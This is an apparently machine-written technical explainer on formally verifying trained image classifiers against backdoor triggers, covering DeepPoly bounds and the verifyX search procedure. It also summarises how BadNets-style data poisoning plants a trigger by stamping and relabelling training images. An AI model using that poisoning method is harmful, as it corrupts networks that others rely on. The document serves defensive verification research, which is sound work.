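# Formally verifying a trained neural network against a backdoor trigger of a given shape

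## What does the verifier have to prove?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a fault planted by an attacker. The network labels ordinary images correctly, but it gives a label chosen by the attacker to almost any image that contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Anyone who downloads a trained network, or pays another company to train one, risks getting one with a backdoor. Measuring the network's accuracy on ordinary images won't reveal it.

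The verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a trigger shape, such as a 3×3 block of pixels with unknown values, and tries to prove either that some values in that block would work as a trigger or that none would. Most other defences look for statistical traces that backdoors tend to leave. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Long Pham and Jun Sun, 2022) and *VPN* (Youcheng Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) present what appear to be the first methods for this kind of proof, and the literature has stayed small since.

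### The network and the planted fault

To the verifier a network is a known function, built up in layers. A greyscale image with $h$ rows and $w$ columns enters as a list of $h \times w$ numbers, each a byte from 0 to 255 divided by 255, so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1. A hidden layer turns its input vector $x$ into

$$y = \sigma(Ax + B),$$

where $A$ is a matrix of weights and $B$ a vector of biases. The part inside the brackets is an affine map: it only multiplies by constants and adds. The activation function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately. The commonest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$; sigmoid and tanh are smooth alternatives. The output layer applies one last affine map and produces a score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Training chooses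 the numbers in $A$ and $B$. Verification starts afterwards, when they are constants.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) showed how to plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, without changing the architecture. Their first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and added a trigger to the bottom right corner of each copy, either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels. They gave the copies the labels the attacker wanted, added them to the training set and retrained the network. The single-pixel attack raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with an honestly trained network. On images with the trigger, the poisoned network missed the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The attack still worked when the poisoned copies made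 up only 10% of the training data.

The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. Three networks, each poisoned with a different sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), labelled 90% to 94% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and his co-authors also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

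These attacks are narrower than the one the verifiers mainly check for. Each single-target MNIST backdoor made the network label one chosen digit as one other digit (Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs), and the traffic-sign backdoor affected only stop signs, which the network labeled as speed-limit signs. Pham and Sun consider a trigger that produces the attacker's label on any image. To plant one for their tests, they stamped a white 3×3 square in a corner of 20% of the training images, gave all of those images the same target label, and trained the network from scratch. Checking for the narrower attack needs no new theory, because the verifier can check only images of the chosen digit.

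### The trigger, stated exactly

A *trigger* $S$ is a block of pixel values that an attacker writes over part of an image to make the network output the *target label* $y^*$. The trigger's *shape* is the size and form of the block, which is $h_s \times w_s$ pixels for a rectangle. The verifier's user chooses the shape in advance, but the pixel values are unknown. The *position* $(a,b)$ is the location of the block's top left corner, which is the same for every image.

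Stamping the trigger on an image $I$ gives a new image $I_S$:

$$I_S[i,j] = \begin{cases} S[i-a,\; j-b] & \text{if } a \le i < a+h_s \text{ and } b \le j < b+w_s,\\ I[i,j] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The trigger's pixels replace the image's pixels inside the block, and the rest of the image is unchanged. A colour image has three such grids of numbers, and the formula applies to each. The original pixels under the block are lost, which matters for the example below. Triggers that blend into the image, or vary from one image to the next, need a different formula.

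Now take a set $X$ of images. For one position and one target label, the verifier has to decide whether this statement is true:

$$\exists\, S \in [0,1]^{h_s \times w_s} \quad \forall\, I \in X: \quad N(I_S) \text{ gives the label } y^*.$$

The verifier must determine whether any pixel values for the trigger send every image in the set to the target label. To clear the network for that set, it must show that no such values exist at any position, for any target label the user cares about. A 3×3 block fits into a 28×28 image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so ten labels make 6,760 separate questions. Brute force is infeasible for each of them, because nine pixels with 256 possible values each allow $256^9$ triggers, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

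Papers differ on what the two quantifiers range over. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) restricts each trigger pixel to a finite list of values, as in an image file, and requires the trigger to work on every input in a region defined by linear inequalities. The 2022 methods let each pixel take any real value in its range and require the trigger to work on a finite list of images. If no real pixel values between 0 and 1 work, then no byte values work either. But a trigger with real-valued pixels may stop working after rounding, so it needs to be tested again.

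The images also need to be chosen with some care, because an image provides little evidence about a trigger if the network already gives it the target label or misclassifies it without the trigger. Pham and Sun remove both kinds before they start. Sun and colleagues keep only the images that the network classifies correctly, but some of those may already belong to the target class.

An attacker also doesn't need a trigger that works on *every* image. In the six poisoned networks that Sun's group trained, the planted triggers worked on between 98.9% and 100% of test images. The *success rate* of a trigger is the share of images that receive the target label once they carry it. Pham and Sun require the verifier to show that no trigger of the given shape, at any position, reaches a success rate of at least $\theta$, where $\theta$ might be 0.8 or 0.9. Sun and colleagues instead allow a fixed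 number $k$ of misses in the set. A trigger that works on 99% of all images will, more often than not, fail on at least one of a hundred random ones. A proof that no trigger flips all hundred would then be correct but would not rule that trigger out. Ruling it out requires a statistical argument in addition to the logical one.

### An example with three images

A network with two inputs is enough to show most of what makes the problem awkward. One input is the trigger pixel $t$, which can take any value in $[0,1]$. The other is an ordinary image pixel $p$, which the attacker cannot touch. The hidden layer has two ReLU neurons, whose inputs are $t+p-1$ and $1-t-p$. The output layer adds the two neurons to get the score of the target label, and gives the only other label a constant score:

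$$\text{target} = \mathrm{ReLU}(t+p-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-t-p), \qquad \text{other} = 0.3.$$

At most one of the two neurons is positive at a time, so the target score is the distance between $t+p$ and 1. An image's label changes to the target when that distance exceeds 0.3.

The set $X$ holds three images, which differ in $p$. (Each also has a value of its own where the trigger goes, but the stamp overwrites it.) Image A has $p=0.5$, so its target score is $|t-0.5|$, and it flips when $t<0.2$ or $t>0.8$. For image B, with $p=1$, the score is $t$ itself, and the image flips when $t>0.3$. Image C has $p=0$ and a score of $1-t$, so it flips when $t<0.7$. Going through the possible values of $t$ from left to right gives the whole answer:

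| Trigger pixel | A ($p=0.5$) | B ($p=1$) | C ($p=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 \le t < 0.2$ | flips | – | flips |
| $0.2 \le t \le 0.3$ | – | – | flips |
| $0.3 < t < 0.7$ | – | flips | flips |
| $0.7 \le t \le 0.8$ | – | flips | – |
| $0.8 < t \le 1$ | flips | flips | – |

A trigger value of 0.9 flips A and B, 0.1 flips A and C, and 0.5 flips B and C, so every pair of images has a trigger. No row has three flips, so no trigger works on all three images, and the best possible success rate on this set is two thirds. If one miss is acceptable ($k=1$ in the notation of Sun and colleagues), the same network counts as poisoned.

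### Why local robustness is a different question

Most tools for verifying neural networks try to prove *local robustness*, which means that no change within a permitted range alters the label the network gives a particular image. An attack on local robustness can use a different change for each image, but a backdoor attacker needs one set of pixel values that works for all of them.

In the three-image example, the two questions have opposite answers. If $t$ can differ between images, all three flip, A and C at $t=0$ and B at $t=1$. None of the images is robust to a change of that one pixel, but the network has no trigger that works on the whole set. The questions differ logically only in the order of the quantifiers. "For every image there is a pixel value that flips it" is true here, but "there is a pixel value that flips every image" is false.

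Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) make this point in terms of accuracy in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. They study universal perturbations, where a single change applied to many inputs makes the network misclassify most of them. Their perturbation adds a small amount to each pixel, whereas Pham and Sun overwrite a block. The worst accuracy when every image gets its own perturbation is never higher than the worst accuracy when all images share one, so a certificate for the first case is also valid for the second, though often a very weak one. For example, if "other" is the correct label for A, B and C, the worst accuracy is 0 when each image can have a different pixel value and 1/3 when all three share the same value.

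So a local robustness tool can sometimes rule out a trigger. If it proves that one image in $X$ keeps its label whatever pixel values fill the block, then no trigger at that position can flip the whole set. If every image can be flipped separately, the verifier still has to search for a single trigger that flips them all. This search seems to be harder in principle as well as in practice. Wurm proves that, for pixel values from a finite list, no fixed procedure that uses reasonably few robustness checks can always settle the trigger question, unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false.

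Randomised smoothing, the other main way to get guarantees against backdoors, certifies a training procedure. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) add noise to many copies of the training set, train a classifier on each, and prove that the classifiers' combined prediction for a test image is the same with or without a backdoor pattern of limited size in the data. Zeng and colleagues point out that smoothing methods need the training data and work only with particular learning algorithms, so they don't help someone who has only the finished network.

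### Three verdicts

The verifier can return one of three verdicts. SAFE means no trigger of the given shape sends every image in the set to the target label. UNSAFE means the verifier has found such a trigger and can produce it. UNKNOWN means it has established neither. When the question is about a success rate, the trigger only has to send at least that fraction of the images to the target label.

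Anyone can check an UNSAFE verdict in seconds by stamping the trigger on the images and running the network, although this doesn't show whether anybody planted the trigger. A SAFE verdict is a claim about every possible combination of pixel values. There is no comparable way to test it from outside, so it is only as trustworthy as the reasoning that produced it. A verifier is *sound* if it never calls a network safe when a trigger exists. It is *complete* if it always decides between SAFE and UNSAFE when given enough time. A program that always returns UNKNOWN is sound, so a useful verifier must also reach a decision on most of the networks that people give it.

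Leaving out the third verdict can make a verifier unsound. In Sun and colleagues' published pseudocode for VPN, the search for pixel values returns "invalid" both when the solver has proved that no values work and when it has run out of time. The main loop then counts either case as evidence that the network is not poisoned. Taken literally, the pseudocode would clear a backdoored network if the solver timed out often enough.

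Pham and Sun sort existing network verifiers into exact and approximate ones. Exact methods describe each neuron precisely and are both sound and complete, but they work only on small networks and have trouble with activation functions other than ReLU. Approximate methods replace the network with a simpler description that includes everything the network can do and possibly more. They can handle larger networks and also sigmoid and tanh activations, but they are not complete. Pham and Sun's own verifier is approximate, and it returns UNSAFE only after confirming that a concrete trigger works on the real network. On images A, B and C, where the right verdict is SAFE, a verifier of this kind will either find the proof or return UNKNOWN. It cannot return UNSAFE, because no trigger exists.

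## How does abstract interpretation turn an unknown trigger into linear constraints?

A SAFE verdict covers too many triggers for the verifier to run the network on each one, so it has to analyze them all together. This is easy for the network's affine maps, because applying one to nine unknown pixels gives a linear expression in those pixels, and standard solvers can handle thousands of linear inequalities at once.

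Activation functions are the obstacle to linear constraints. A ReLU neuron outputs either its input or zero, so an exact description, such as the one Wurm uses, needs an "or" for each neuron, and each "or" can double the number of cases. Pham and Sun avoid these cases by replacing every activation function with a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound.

Pham and Sun's method is a form of abstract interpretation, which *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes as a theory for soundly approximating what a program does. Software engineers had long used it to check programs without running them. Pham and Sun credit *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), with first applying it to neural networks.

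### Following a set of images through the layers

The verifier starts with all the versions of one image that differ only inside the trigger block, and encloses them in a simple geometric shape. For each layer, it then computes a new shape that contains every output the layer could produce from the previous shape. The last shape contains every combination of scores that the network can give to any of these images, and usually some that it can't.

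If the target label scores lower than some other label everywhere in the last shape, no pixel values in the block can change the image's label to the target. If the target label scores highest somewhere in the shape, such a change may still be impossible, because the network may never produce the outputs in that part. Researchers call the family of shapes a method allows its *abstract domain*, and choosing this domain is the main decision in designing this kind of verifier.

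Intervals are the simplest choice. The verifier keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron. ReLU turns the range $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. In the three-image example, image A has $p = 0.5$, so the inputs to its two hidden neurons are $t-0.5$ and $0.5-t$. As the trigger pixel $t$ goes from 0 to 1, both inputs range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, and both outputs range from 0 to 0.5. The target score is the sum of the two outputs, so interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 1.

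The true maximum is 0.5. A score of 1 would need both neurons at their highest values, but the first reaches its highest value only at $t=1$ and the second only at $t=0$. The two intervals contain no information about how the neurons depend on $t$, so the sum combines values that never occur together. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, describes interval propagation as giving each neuron its own worst case in the previous layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a simpler example, a network that adds $x$ to $-x$. Its output is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 the interval method gives $[-1,1]$.

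### Shapes that link the neurons

A *zonotope* fixes this by writing every neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols $\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \ldots$, each ranging from $-1$ to 1. The trigger pixel becomes $t = 0.5 + 0.5\epsilon_1$. The inputs to image A's two neurons are then $0.5\epsilon_1$ and $-0.5\epsilon_1$, which shows that one rises as the other falls. In the textbook's network, the two terms cancel and the zonotope gives exactly 0.

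ReLU still causes trouble when a neuron is *unstable*, meaning that its input can be negative or positive over the trigger values considered. The graph of ReLU then has a bend in it, and no single linear expression fits. The textbook's rule encloses the bend in a parallelogram. For an input $x$ with range $[l,u]$, the output becomes

$$\lambda x + \eta + \eta\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \eta = \frac{u(1-\lambda)}{2},$$

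where $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh symbol that stands for the uncertainty the rule has added. For image A, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.125$. The two outputs are $0.25\epsilon_1 + 0.125 + 0.125\epsilon_2$ and $-0.25\epsilon_1 + 0.125 + 0.125\epsilon_3$. When the verifier adds them, $\epsilon_1$ disappears, and what remains lies between 0 and 0.5. That is the true range of the target score.

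*Polyhedra* are more general still. The verifier may use any set of linear inequalities, so it can enclose the bend in the smallest convex region that contains it, a triangle bounded by $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$ and a sloping line on top. Roth notes that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU neuron can be tighter. However, polyhedra can require a lot of computation, because the verifier has to solve an optimisation problem to find the largest value of one neuron, and the number of inequalities can grow exponentially from layer to layer.

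### DeepPoly

Pham and Sun chose a restricted kind of polyhedron called DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. The verifier first splits each hidden neuron into two, one for the affine step and one for the activation function. It then stores four things for every neuron:

- a linear lower bound, written in terms of earlier neurons;
- a linear upper bound, also in terms of earlier neurons;
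- two plain numbers, $l$ and $u$, between which the neuron's value must lie.

For an affine step the two linear bounds are the same expression, so nothing is lost. For a ReLU step with input $x$ and output $y$ there are three cases. If $u \le 0$, the output is always 0. If $l \ge 0$, the output equals the input. Both of these are exact as well. If the neuron is unstable, the verifier uses the bounds

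$$\lambda x \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad \lambda = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

The upper bound is the straight line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$. Both points lie on the graph of ReLU, and between them the graph never rises above the line. The lower bound is either $0$ or $x$, and each is valid because ReLU is never less than either. The region between the upper and lower bounds has area $\tfrac12 u(u-l)$ if the lower bound is $0$, and $\tfrac12(-l)(u-l)$ if it is $x$. The verifier uses the lower bound that gives the smaller area, which is $0$ when $u \le -l$ and $x$ otherwise.

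Keeping both lower bounds would give the full triangle, but Singh and colleagues allow only one per neuron to prevent the number of bounds from growing exponentially. If a neuron in the next layer adds up $p$ unstable neurons with two possible lower bounds each, the sum has $2^p$ possible lower bounds, and the number multiplies again in later layers. With one lower bound per neuron, the total number of linear bounds is always twice the number of neurons.

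### Back-substitution

The rules above need numeric bounds $l$ and $u$ for each neuron, and the tighter these are, the more precise the analysis. DeepPoly computes them by substituting linear expressions, because using only the previous layer's numeric bounds would bring back the weakness of intervals. To find an upper bound for a neuron, the verifier starts with the neuron's linear upper bound. It replaces each earlier neuron in that expression with the earlier neuron's own linear upper bound if the coefficient is positive, or its linear lower bound if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only input pixels are left, then sets each trigger pixel to 0 or 1, whichever makes the expression larger. To find a lower bound, it starts with the neuron's linear lower bound and reverses these choices.

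For image A, both neurons have $l=-0.5$ and $u=0.5$, so each output is at most $0.5x + 0.25$, where $x$ is that neuron's input. Substituting $t-0.5$ for the first input gives $0.5t$. Substituting $0.5-t$ for the second gives $0.5(1-t)$. The target score is therefore at most

$$0.5t + 0.5(1-t) = 0.5.$$

The trigger pixel cancels, as it should, and the bound is half of what intervals gave.

Images B and C have no unstable neurons, so DeepPoly loses no precision on them. The inputs to the neurons are $t$ and $-t$ for B, and $t-1$ and $1-t$ for C, and none of them changes sign as $t$ goes from 0 to 1.

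Back-substitution doesn't always give bounds as good as those on image A. Singh and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs between $-1$ and 1. The network computes their sum and difference, applies ReLU to each, and adds the results. Using only the previous layer's numeric bounds would give an upper bound of 4. Back-substitution lowers this to 3, but the true maximum is 2.

The table compares the domains on a single unstable neuron whose input ranges from $-3$ to 1, and on the target score of image A.

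| Domain | Region around the bend | Area of the region | Upper bound for image A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | rectangle | 4 | 1 |
| Zonotopes | parallelogram | 3 | 0.5 |
| DeepPoly | triangle with one lower line | 2 | 0.5 |
| General polyhedra | smallest triangle | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A smaller area usually, but not always, gives a tighter result at the output. For example, the parallelogram is smaller than the rectangle but includes negative outputs, which the rectangle excludes.

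### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh have no bend, but they are curved everywhere, so no interval of inputs gives an exact linear description unless it is a single point. Both are S-shaped. They get steeper up to $x=0$ and flatter after it. Writing $g$ for either function, DeepPoly uses two slopes:

$$\lambda = \frac{g(u)-g(l)}{u-l}, \qquad \lambda' = \min\big(g'(l),\, g'(u)\big).$$

The first is the slope of the chord between the two ends of the range. The second is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, which is also the smallest slope anywhere between them. The linear bounds are

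$$\text{lower: } g(l) + \begin{cases}\lambda(x-l) & \text{if } l>0\\ \lambda'(x-l) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{upper: } g(u) + \begin{cases}\lambda(x-u) & \text{if } u\le 0\\ \lambda'(x-u) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When all the inputs are positive, the curve lies above its chord, so the chord can be the lower bound. When none are positive, the curve lies below its chord, so the chord can be the upper bound. In the remaining cases, the verifier draws a line with slope $\lambda'$ from one end of the curve. The curve's slope is at least $\lambda'$ everywhere, so the line stays on the correct side of the curve.

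These bounds can be very loose. If the input ranges from $-2$ to 2, the two lines for sigmoid are parallel and 0.34 apart, about a third of its output range of 1. For tanh they are 1.65 apart, out of a range of 2. Pham and Sun's verifier cleared tanh networks less often than ReLU or sigmoid networks of the same size, and they think the looseness of these bounds is the most likely reason.

### Why a proof with these bounds counts as a proof

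Singh and colleagues prove each rule sound separately. If the real values of the earlier neurons satisfy their bounds, so does the real value of the new neuron. Since the input pixels satisfy their bounds, every later neuron does too, through to the output layer. The final shape therefore contains every set of scores the network can produce from those inputs.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds, so a computed bound may be slightly too low or too high. Singh and colleagues replace each coefficient with a tiny interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. Pham and Sun rely on the DeepPoly paper for soundness and don't discuss rounding in their own program, which also passes its constraints to a commercial solver, Gurobi. A SAFE verdict that depends on a very small margin would therefore need a closer look.

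The evidence that DeepPoly is tighter than earlier domains comes from local robustness tests. Singh and colleagues let every pixel of an image change by up to $\epsilon$ and counted the images for which each method could prove that the label stays the same. They compared DeepPoly with DeepZ, a zonotope method from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018). On an MNIST network with nine hidden layers and $\epsilon = 0.01$, DeepPoly proved this for 69% of the images and DeepZ for 46%. On a tanh network with $\epsilon = 0.015$, DeepPoly proved it for 94% and DeepZ for 1%.

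DeepPoly didn't always outperform DeepZ. On a large convolutional network whose training had made it easier to verify, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, DeepZ proved 79% of the cases in an average of 7 seconds, while DeepPoly proved 78% in 61 seconds. All of these tests let 784 pixels change slightly, whereas a 3×3 trigger has nine pixels that can take any value. Pham and Sun chose DeepPoly for its balance of precision and speed, but they didn't test another domain on triggers, so their results don't show how much the choice matters there.

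### The attack condition for one image

With these bounds the verifier can write down the *attack condition* for an image $I$, the constraint that the trigger pixels must satisfy to flip $I$ to the target label. Pham and Sun build it from three parts, all of which must hold together:

$$\phi_I \;\equiv\; pre_I \,\wedge\, \mathcal{A}_I \,\wedge\, post_I.$$

The first part, $pre_I$, describes the stamped image. Let $P$ be the set of pixels that the block covers at the chosen position. Each pixel $j$ in $P$ gets an unknown $x_j$ with $0 \le x_j \le 1$, and the network's input at that pixel must equal $x_j$. At every other pixel $j$, the input must equal the image's pixel value $I[j]$. The original pixels inside the block don't appear in these constraints.

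The second part, $\mathcal{A}_I$, contains the DeepPoly bounds of every neuron for this image and position. Each neuron contributes four inequalities, two from its linear bounds and two from its numeric bounds. Pham and Sun's example digit classifier has three hidden layers of ten neurons each and ten output labels. Splitting each hidden layer into an affine step and an activation step gives 70 neurons beyond the input, so $\mathcal{A}_I$ consists of 280 inequalities.

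The third part, $post_I$, is the condition that the attack succeeds, meaning that the target label's score is greater than every other label's. For ten labels, this adds nine inequalities.

Written out for image A, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the outputs of the two hidden neurons, the condition comes down to this:

$$0 \le t \le 1, \qquad 0 \le z_1 \le 0.5t, \qquad 0 \le z_2 \le 0.5(1-t), \qquad z_1 + z_2 > 0.3.$$

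The lower bounds are 0 because $u = -l$ for both neurons. The condition is $t > 0.3$ for image B and $t < 0.7$ for image C, and both match the real network exactly.

If some trigger flips $I$, then running the network on the stamped image gives each neuron a value, and these values satisfy all three parts. So if $\phi_I$ has no solution, no trigger at that position flips $I$. The reverse doesn't hold, because a solution may contain a trigger that doesn't flip $I$ in the real network. For example, image A's condition has a solution for every $t$ from 0 to 1 (setting $z_1$ and $z_2$ to their upper limits makes the sum 0.5), but the real network gives A the target label only when $t<0.2$ or $t>0.8$. Such spurious solutions cause false alarms.

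Sometimes the solver's first solution is a working trigger. Pham and Sun give an example with two pixels, one fixed at 0.5 and the other free to act as the trigger. Their solver returns 0 for the trigger pixel. When they run the actual network on the stamped image, the target label scores 1 and the other label scores 0, so it works.

This method works well for small triggers. In the first layer, a neuron's input is a constant, set by its bias and the fixed pixels, plus a weighted sum of the nine trigger pixels. If the constant is large compared with those nine weights, the trigger can't change the sign of the input, and the neuron is stable. In a convolutional network, a first-layer neuron that takes input only from pixels outside the block is constant. As the block grows, more neurons become unstable and the bounds get looser. Pham and Sun expect that their verifier would often fail to reach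 a decision for a trigger covering the whole image.

To handle other kinds of trigger, only $pre_I$ has to change. The set $P$ doesn't have to be a rectangle. For a trigger that blends into the image with a known strength $\alpha$, the input at pixel $j$ becomes $(1-\alpha)I[j] + \alpha x_j$, which is still linear.

Pham and Sun also suggest checking an irregular trigger by choosing a square large enough to cover it, and they say the result would still be sound. This is true for a single image, because the pixels in the square that the irregular trigger doesn't cover can take the values the image already has there. It isn't true in general for several images, because a square trigger must set these pixels to the same values on every image, while the irregular trigger leaves them unchanged, and they can differ between images. A verifier could therefore rule out all square triggers and miss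 an irregular one that works. Using the exact shape for $P$ avoids this problem.

### The quick check and the cost

Solving $\phi_I$ for every image at every position would take a lot of time, so Pham and Sun try something cheaper first. They look only at the plain numbers of the output layer and ask whether

$$u_{y^*} > l_j \quad \text{for every label } j \ne y^*,$$

where $u_{y^*}$ is the highest score that the bounds allow for the target label and $l_j$ is the lowest score that they allow for label $j$. If this fails for even one label, the target can never win, and no trigger at this position flips the image. The verifier then skips the remaining images at that position.

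All three images in the example pass the check, because the other label's score is 0.3 and the target can reach at least 0.5. If the other label had a constant score of 0.6, image A would fail, and the verifier would need no further checks at that position. With intervals, A would still pass, because 1 is greater than 0.6.

The quick check can let through an image that no trigger could flip. In the example network from Singh and colleagues, the first output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. If the second is the target label, the check lets the image through, because the second output's upper bound of 2 is greater than the first's lower bound of 1. But both outputs contain the same hidden neuron, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and back-substitution on the difference shows that the first output is always at least 1 higher. In a case like this, the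 solver would find that $\phi_I$ has no solution, because the attack condition includes the linear bounds that relate the two outputs. Pham and Sun say that the quick check reduces the overhead of calling the solver, but they don't report how many calls it saves.

Most of the remaining cost comes from computing the bounds. To back-substitute for one neuron, the verifier passes through up to $l$ layers, where $l$ now stands for the number of layers, and each pass takes about $n^2$ operations if the widest layer has $n$ neurons. There are at most $l \times n$ neurons, so one image at one position costs

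$$O(n^2 \cdot l) \times (l \cdot n) = O(l^2 \cdot n^3).$$

Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the computation needed for the analysis by up to eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by up to four.

The verifier repeats this analysis for every possible trigger position. For a 3×3 block on MNIST and one target label, it analyses the network 676 times in the best case, where the first image rules out a trigger at each position, and 67,600 times in the worst case with a hundred images. The positions are independent, so several processors can check them in parallel. The bounds in $\mathcal{A}_I$ don't depend on the target label either, so a verifier could compute them once and use them for all ten labels, but Pham and Sun ran a separate process for each label.

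## How does the verifier search for one trigger that works on every image?

The attack condition for one image describes the pixel values that might flip that image. A trigger has to flip every image in the set with the same values, so Pham and Sun combine the images' conditions into one system of constraints and use a solver to look for values that satisfy it. Their procedure, *verifyX*, takes a network, a set $X$ of images, a trigger shape and one target label, and returns SAFE, UNSAFE or UNKNOWN.

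### The loop over positions

The position of the block determines which pixels are unknown and which are constants, so verifyX builds a new system of constraints for each position. For a 3×3 block on a 28×28 image, it goes through the 676 positions one after another. At each position it does the following:

1. It starts a system of constraints $\phi$ that contains only the permitted range of each trigger pixel, $0 \le x_j \le 1$.
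2. It works out the attack condition $\phi_I$ for the next image and checks whether $\phi_I$ has any solution. The quick check on the output bounds comes first, and the solver takes over if that is inconclusive.
3. If $\phi_I$ has no solution, no trigger at this position can flip that image, and verifyX moves on to the next position. Otherwise it adds $\phi_I$ to $\phi$ and returns to step 2 until it has gone through all the images.
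4. It passes the complete system $\phi$ to Gurobi.
5. If Gurobi proves that $\phi$ has no solution, no trigger at this position works on the whole set, and verifyX moves on. In every other case, including a timeout, it tries to produce a trigger that works on the real network.
6. If it succeeds, it stops and returns UNSAFE with the trigger. If it fails, it marks the position as undecided and moves on.

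After checking the last of the 676 positions, verifyX returns SAFE if it has ruled out a trigger at every position and UNKNOWN if at least one is undecided. Pham and Sun let verifyX continue after an undecided position, even though it can no longer return SAFE, because a later position may still yield a real trigger.

Step 3 saves the most work when an image that no trigger can flip comes early in the list. The order of the images therefore affects the running time, but it can change the verdict only if the solver runs out of time.

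### One set of trigger pixels for all the images

Each image needs its own variables for the neurons, because the same trigger produces different neuron values on different images. The trigger pixels, however, have only one set of variables. If $x$ stands for the trigger pixels and $z^I$ for the neuron values of image $I$, the complete system is

$$\phi \;\equiv\; \bigwedge_{j} \,(0 \le x_j \le 1) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{I \in X} \phi_I(x, z^I).$$

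Pham and Sun's example digit classifier has 70 neurons after the input layer, and each image needs its own variable for each neuron. A hundred images require 7,000 neuron variables, 28,000 inequalities for the neuron bounds and 900 more for the success of the attack. Only the nine trigger pixels, which all the images share, connect one image's constraints to another's. If each image had its own nine trigger variables, the system would split into a hundred separate problems, and solving them would only show which images can be flipped individually.

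The effect of the shared variables is visible if we change the three-image example so that the other label scores 0.6 instead of 0.3 and the set contains only images B and C. The target score is $t$ for B and $1-t$ for C, so B flips when $t > 0.6$ and C flips when $t < 0.4$. Each image can be flipped on its own, but no single value of $t$ flips both. Because DeepPoly is exact on these two images, verifyX would prove the network SAFE for this pair.

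Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, make this point for universal perturbations and write the joint test for two images as a minimisation. Applied to B and C, with $s$ as an extra variable, it becomes

$$\min\, s \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.6 - t \le s, \qquad t - 0.4 \le s, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The left sides of the first two constraints are the other label's leads over the target on B and on C. The smallest possible $s$ is 0.1, at $t = 0.5$, so whatever value the trigger pixel takes, the other label stays ahead by at least 0.1 on at least one of the two images. Each lead can fall to $-0.4$ on its own, so a tool that checks one image at a time would report that both can be flipped, but couldn't determine whether a single trigger flips both.

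Banerjee and Singh also prove that this joint linear program is exact for fixed linear bounds, meaning that it rules out a common perturbation whenever the bounds are good enough to do so. The same reasoning applies to $\phi$. When Gurobi finds a solution, the bounds do not exclude a shared trigger, and a better way of combining the images wouldn't change that.

Better bounds might, though. Both verifyX and the method of Zeng and colleagues that Banerjee and Singh set out to improve compute each image's bounds separately and consider the images together only in the solver. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\alpha x$ is a valid lower bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Banerjee and Singh's own verifier, RACoon, adjusts these slopes for all the images together, so that the bounds suit the joint question.

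### Why a fixed target label keeps the problem linear

The constraints that Pham and Sun describe are all linear: the pixel ranges, the DeepPoly bounds and the nine score comparisons for each image, which must all hold at once. Gurobi therefore solves an ordinary linear program with no integer variables.

Using an exact description of a ReLU network takes much more computation. Banerjee and Singh note that, in the worst case, it needs a number of integer variables proportional to the number of ReLU neurons times the number of images, and the computation needed to solve the problem can grow exponentially with the number of integer variables. With 30 ReLU neurons and 100 images, that could mean 3,000 integer variables.

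Linear solvers don't accept strict inequalities such as "the target score is greater than the other score". The linear program can use "greater than or equal to" instead, which also allows ties but keeps every SAFE verdict valid. If it instead requires the target score to be higher by some small margin, it could miss a trigger that produces a smaller lead and wrongly return SAFE. Pham and Sun don't say which they use.

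The problem stops being linear if the attacker is content with *any* wrong label. Gu and colleagues described an attack of this kind, which makes the network misclassify images of one class without steering them to a particular label. An image with correct label $c$ then counts as flipped if label 0 beats $c$, or label 1 does, and so on through the nine wrong labels. A linear program can't express this "or". One way around it is to solve a separate system for every combination of wrong labels, but five images already have $9^5 = 59{,}049$ combinations. The other way is to give each image nine variables $b_j$ that can only be 0 or 1, with the constraints

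$$s_j \;\ge\; s_c - M(1-b_j) \quad \text{for each } j \ne c, \qquad \sum_{j \ne c} b_j \ge 1,$$

where $s_j$ is the score of label $j$ and $M$ is a number larger than any possible gap between two scores. Setting $b_j = 1$ forces label $j$ to score at least as high as the correct label, and setting $b_j = 0$ removes that requirement. A hundred images would need 900 such variables.

Pham and Sun expect these constraints to be harder to solve but didn't test them. Running verifyX once for each target label would miss a trigger that turns one image into a 3 and another into an 8.

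### From a solution to a working trigger

A solution to $\phi$ contains a value for each trigger pixel. Pham and Sun's verifier first stamps these values on every image in the set and runs the real network on the results. If all the images receive the target label, the search ends.

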